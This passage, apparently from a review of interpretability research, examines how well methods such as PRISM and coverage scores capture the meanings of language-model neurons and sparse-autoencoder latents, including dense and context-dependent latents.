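A description can also be too narrow and cover only one of several meanings. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, therefore gave each neuron or latent five descriptions:

1. Run the model on excerpts of web text, each 512 tokens long, and average the latent's activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of these averages.
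3. Sort the excerpts into five clusters with similar content.
4. Have a language model write a label for each cluster, based on its 20 most strongly activating excerpts.
5. Turn the labels into vectors and compute the average cosine between them.

A high average means that the five labels are similar, which suggests that the neuron or latent has a single meaning. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but its labels here included ones as different as quantities and indefinite articles. The latents from Gemma Scope had the most similar labels of the four sets tested. Seven people also rated eight neurons and latents, and their ratings largely agreed with the score.

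To see whether the labels were accurate, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts to fit each one. They then measured how well the neuron or latent separated these texts from 1,000 random ones. The table gives the average ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

| | One description, from earlier methods | Average of the five labels | Best of the five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
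| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column takes the best of five attempts, which raises its scores. With only ten texts per label, the best of five meaningless labels would score about 0.6 by chance. The neurons in both models scored clearly higher than that, but the SAE latents did not. The published formula also counts ties as failures, which would lower the scores for SAE latents because these latents are zero on most texts.

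Neither part of the method works well for a latent with a broad meaning. Suppose a latent is active late in every sentence. Its excerpts could be about anything, so the clusters might be recipes, court cases, football and so on. The language model labels one cluster at a time and may well describe its topic, in which case the five labels will differ and the latent will look polysemantic. If the model instead gives the correct label, "late in the sentence", that label will score close to 0.5 on the accuracy test, because the random texts have sentence endings too and the latent can't separate them from texts written to fit the label.

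### How many examples does one meaning cover?

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, used a more direct score. For each latent, they took up to ten random examples that activate it. A language model then looked for the largest group of examples with one meaning in common, and the researchers checked its answers by hand:

coverage score = examples in the largest group / examples judged

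If seven examples are about wine and three are about tax, the score is 0.7. Because the examples are chosen at random, they include weak activations, which PRISM leaves out.

Their main result relates this score to the geometry of the dictionary. They prove that if every two directions in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2K − 1), an activation that is a sum of at most K directions cannot be written as any other such sum. The limit is 0.026 for K = 20 and 0.010 for K = 50. They measure overlap after a rescaling that removes the bias most activations have towards one common direction. Real dictionaries have some pairs with larger overlaps, so they define stability as the largest fraction q for which the condition holds when K and the overlap are both set at their q-th quantiles. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE design, stability and the coverage score had a rank correlation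 of 0.71.

However, the scoring rules require the common meaning to be reasonably specific and exclude an "overly broad superordinate category" such as "words". For ordinary text, the language model must also group the examples by the meaning or semantic function of the highlighted token, which rules out grouping them by position.

For example, suppose a latent is active in the last third of every sentence. Ten random examples might highlight the tokens "Paris", "Ohio", "Norway", "salt", "1987", "quickly", "him", "appeal", "blue" and "of". The largest group with a specific meaning is the three places, so the latent scores 0.3. If position counted as a meaning, it would score 1. A latent with five examples about dice and five about poetry would score 0.5, so the latent with two unrelated meanings scores higher than the one with a single broad meaning.

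Some rule against vague meanings is necessary, because otherwise "words" would give every latent a perfect score. But a description's ability to predict when the latent is inactive is a better criterion than its breadth. Suppose we add ten tokens from the same sentences on which the latent is inactive, and use each description to sort all twenty:

| Latent | Description | Active tokens sorted correctly | Inactive tokens sorted correctly | Accuracy |
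|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late in the sentence | "a word" | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 50% |
| Late in the sentence | "a place" | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 65% |
| Late in the sentence | "late in the sentence" | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 95% |
| Dice and poetry | "dice" | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 75% |

The position latent now scores higher, and "a word" does no better than guessing. Korznikov and colleagues used a similar test for the neurons in their sparse transformer. The test still needs a rule against descriptions that join unrelated things with "or", since "dice or poetry" would get every answer right. The inactive tokens also need to come from the same sentences as the active ones, because otherwise the topic could reveal the answer.

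The coverage score is also biased towards latents that are rarely active. Any single example counts as a group, so the lowest possible score is 0.1 with ten examples, 0.5 with two and 1 with one. Hu and colleagues used about 300,000 activations per layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of about 221,000 latents. If five latents were active on each token, the average latent would have about seven examples in the whole dataset. The examples for one latent from an image model came mostly from one region of one picture.

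Stability also depends on how many latents are active at once. In a top-k SAE on Gemma 2 2B, lowering k from 50 to 20 raised stability from 39% to 85%. Part of the 0.71 correlation may therefore exist because sparser dictionaries do better on both measures.

### Broad or specific, one meaning or several

How many prompts use a direction and how many meanings it has can combine in four ways:

| | One meaning | Several meanings |
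|---|---|---|
| **Broadly shared** | A latent for position in the sentence | A latent that stands for a different topic in each text |
| **Specific** | A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge | A latent for dice rules and poetry (hypothetical) |

The position latent is active in almost every text, and one description predicts where in the text it is active. The bridge latent is active much less often but also has one meaning, at least when strongly active. It had the highest average activation of any latent on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language that Templeton and colleagues show.

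Sun and colleagues' context-binding latents are the best candidates for a direction that is broadly shared and has several meanings. They could also count as having one meaning, such as "the first of the two current topics", just as "she" has one meaning but refers to different people.

A rarely active latent could have two unrelated triggers, but a latent can also seem to have several meanings because its description is poor. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines a latent described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", which is active mainly on words that follow "cup of" or "drank". Another latent, for topics related to coffee, is active on "Africa" in a text about coffee but not in one about zebras. Both latents depend on context, and readers can't tell how much from their descriptions. But a latent that is active only in certain contexts can still mean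 the same thing every time.

Because all four combinations are possible, breadth does not imply polysemanticity. Breadth would still be evidence of polysemanticity if latents with several meanings tended to be broad, but merging a few rare features doesn't make a latent broad. Two unrelated features that are each present on 0.1% of tokens give a latent that is active on about 0.2%, and it would take about 105 such features to pass the 10% mark for dense latents. Most latents with a handful of unrelated triggers will therefore be specific. A dense latent could be a mixture of a hundred features or have one common meaning, and we can't tell which from how often it is active.

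### Would an ideal dictionary contain only sparse features?

Some researchers regard dense latents as a flaw in current SAEs. They think an ideal dictionary would contain only sparse features, each with one meaning, and that today's dense latents are mixtures that better methods can separate.

The theorem of Hu and colleagues is the strongest argument for this. If an activation can be broken down in two ways, there is no fact about which features are present, and so no fact about what each means. Using few directions at a time makes the breakdown unique, even if the dictionary has far more directions than the space has dimensions.

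But the theorem limits only how many directions are active at once, so a dictionary with 20 active latents per token could have the same five active on every token and still meet the condition. The argument therefore supports sparse activations but doesn't rule out dense latents. Real dictionaries also don't fully meet the condition. The best one for Gemma 2 2B had a stability of 99.8%, but it had 221,000 latents, so the remaining 0.2% is about 50 million pairs that overlap too much.

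This view predicts that dense latents will disappear as dictionaries improve. So far they haven't, and Sun and colleagues' retraining test counts against the idea that they are artifacts of training. But a mixture of many rare features would pass the same test, and the dictionaries had at most 32,768 latents. A more informative test would be whether dense latents split up in a dictionary with millions of latents, and whether each piece then has its own meaning.

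Hu and colleagues found little of the one-to-one match between latents and human concepts that one might expect from an ideal dictionary. They compared their latents with 2,135 categories from HowNet, a knowledge base that describes words by basic units of meaning. Only about 1% of the categories had a single latent that matched almost perfectly. In Gemma 2 2B, the best single latent for a category had an average F1 score of 0.31, while combinations averaging 62 latents reached 0.81.

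Broad concepts might therefore exist in the model only as collections of narrow ones. But a dictionary of 147,000 latents is likely to split broad features anyway, and the search for combinations was lenient, accepting any latent for which at least half of the activating entries belonged to the category. If each accepted latent added one correct and one wrong entry, the combination could still reach an F1 of 0.67. The 109 latents for "bacteria" also covered "state funeral" and "campaign for president". Running the same search on random sets of words would show how much of the 0.81 is due to the search.

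### Quantities that are never absent

A second view is that part of the activation is dense by nature and needs a description other than sparse features. Every token has a position in its sentence, and every prediction has some degree of confidence. These quantities are always present and vary only in size, so a direction that represents one of them can have a clear meaning and still be active on every token. If this view is right, trying to make such a direction sparse distorts it, for example by splitting one scale into two latents.

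Hu and colleagues remove that distortion. In their SAE, a latent keeps its value if it is above a positive threshold or below a negative one, so a single latent can cover both ends of a scale. Values in between are still set to zero, which suits a property that is often absent better than one that is always present. It can also be unclear whether a latent with two signs has one meaning or two. When the team matched latents with HowNet categories, they treated the positive and negative sides of each latent as separate candidates. For position, the two sides are the ends of one scale, but for another latent they could be unrelated.

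If this view is right, the other latents should become easier to interpret once something else handles the dense part. Deng and colleagues' results with a linear path support this, but Delisle and Tan got mixed results with a narrower version.

A stronger version of this view is that the dense part has no preferred axes. In that case, SAEs trained with different random seeds should find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. The evidence is mixed. The late-position latent in GPT-2 Small recurred in every SAE that OpenAI examined, but the latents that partly aligned with the first principal component changed between training runs. If there are no preferred axes, it makes little sense to ask whether a single direction is monosemantic, because other sets of axes would describe the subspace equally well.

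Researchers could also test whether the model uses these directions as scales. If it does, steering further along a position direction should gradually raise or lower the probability of a full stop. Sun and colleagues identified position latents by rank correlation, which shows that a latent's value follows position, but not that it has this effect on the output.

### Meanings that hold only within a context

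The third view is the most radical because it conflicts with the assumption behind feature dictionaries that a direction means the same thing in every text. If some directions work like "she" or "Party A", whose referents change from text to text, a description based on many texts can't identify what they refer to, however good the dictionary is. Interpreting them would require knowing what the model has assigned to them in the current text.

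This view predicts that example passages will explain a direction only if they come from the same text. Sun and colleagues' steering experiment gives this some support. The view also predicts that swapping the two topics earlier in the text will swap what each direction does. This second prediction is the decisive one, and it still needs to be tested.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) estimates which direction most promotes the words for a concept in one context, then tests that direction in another. In early layers, the direction was on average less than a tenth as well aligned with the concept as the best direction for the new context. A fixed direction can therefore affect the output much more strongly in some contexts than in others.

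This doesn't rule out a direction with a fixed meaning. Suppose the best direction in each context is the sum of a common part of length 1 and a part of length 3 specific to that context, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between the best directions for two contexts is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, about as low as in the experiment. Yet the common part promotes the concept in every context, and its cosine with each best direction is 1/√10, or 0.32. Averaging the best directions over many contexts would reveal any such common part. The experiment also measures a direction's effect on the output. A direction could have the same cause in every text even if later layers respond to it differently.

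*Beyond a Bag of Features* tests another consequence of fixed meanings. If an activation is a sum of features, adding an adjective to a noun should add latents and leave the noun's latents active. But many of the noun's latents switched off. The adjective may have changed how the model represents the noun, but the SAE could also be responsible. If the SAE has a narrow latent for the whole phrase, feature absorption could switch off the broader ones. Probes for the noun's properties would help distinguish these explanations, because they would still work if only the SAE's latents had changed.

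*From Directions to Regions* (2026) replaces the single dictionary with a collection of local ones. It divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions along which its activations vary. The same direction could then mean one thing in a region for legal text and another in a region for recipes. If this is a better model of meaning, a description of a direction based on one region should predict activations well inside that region and poorly elsewhere. We would expect a position latent's description to work in every region.
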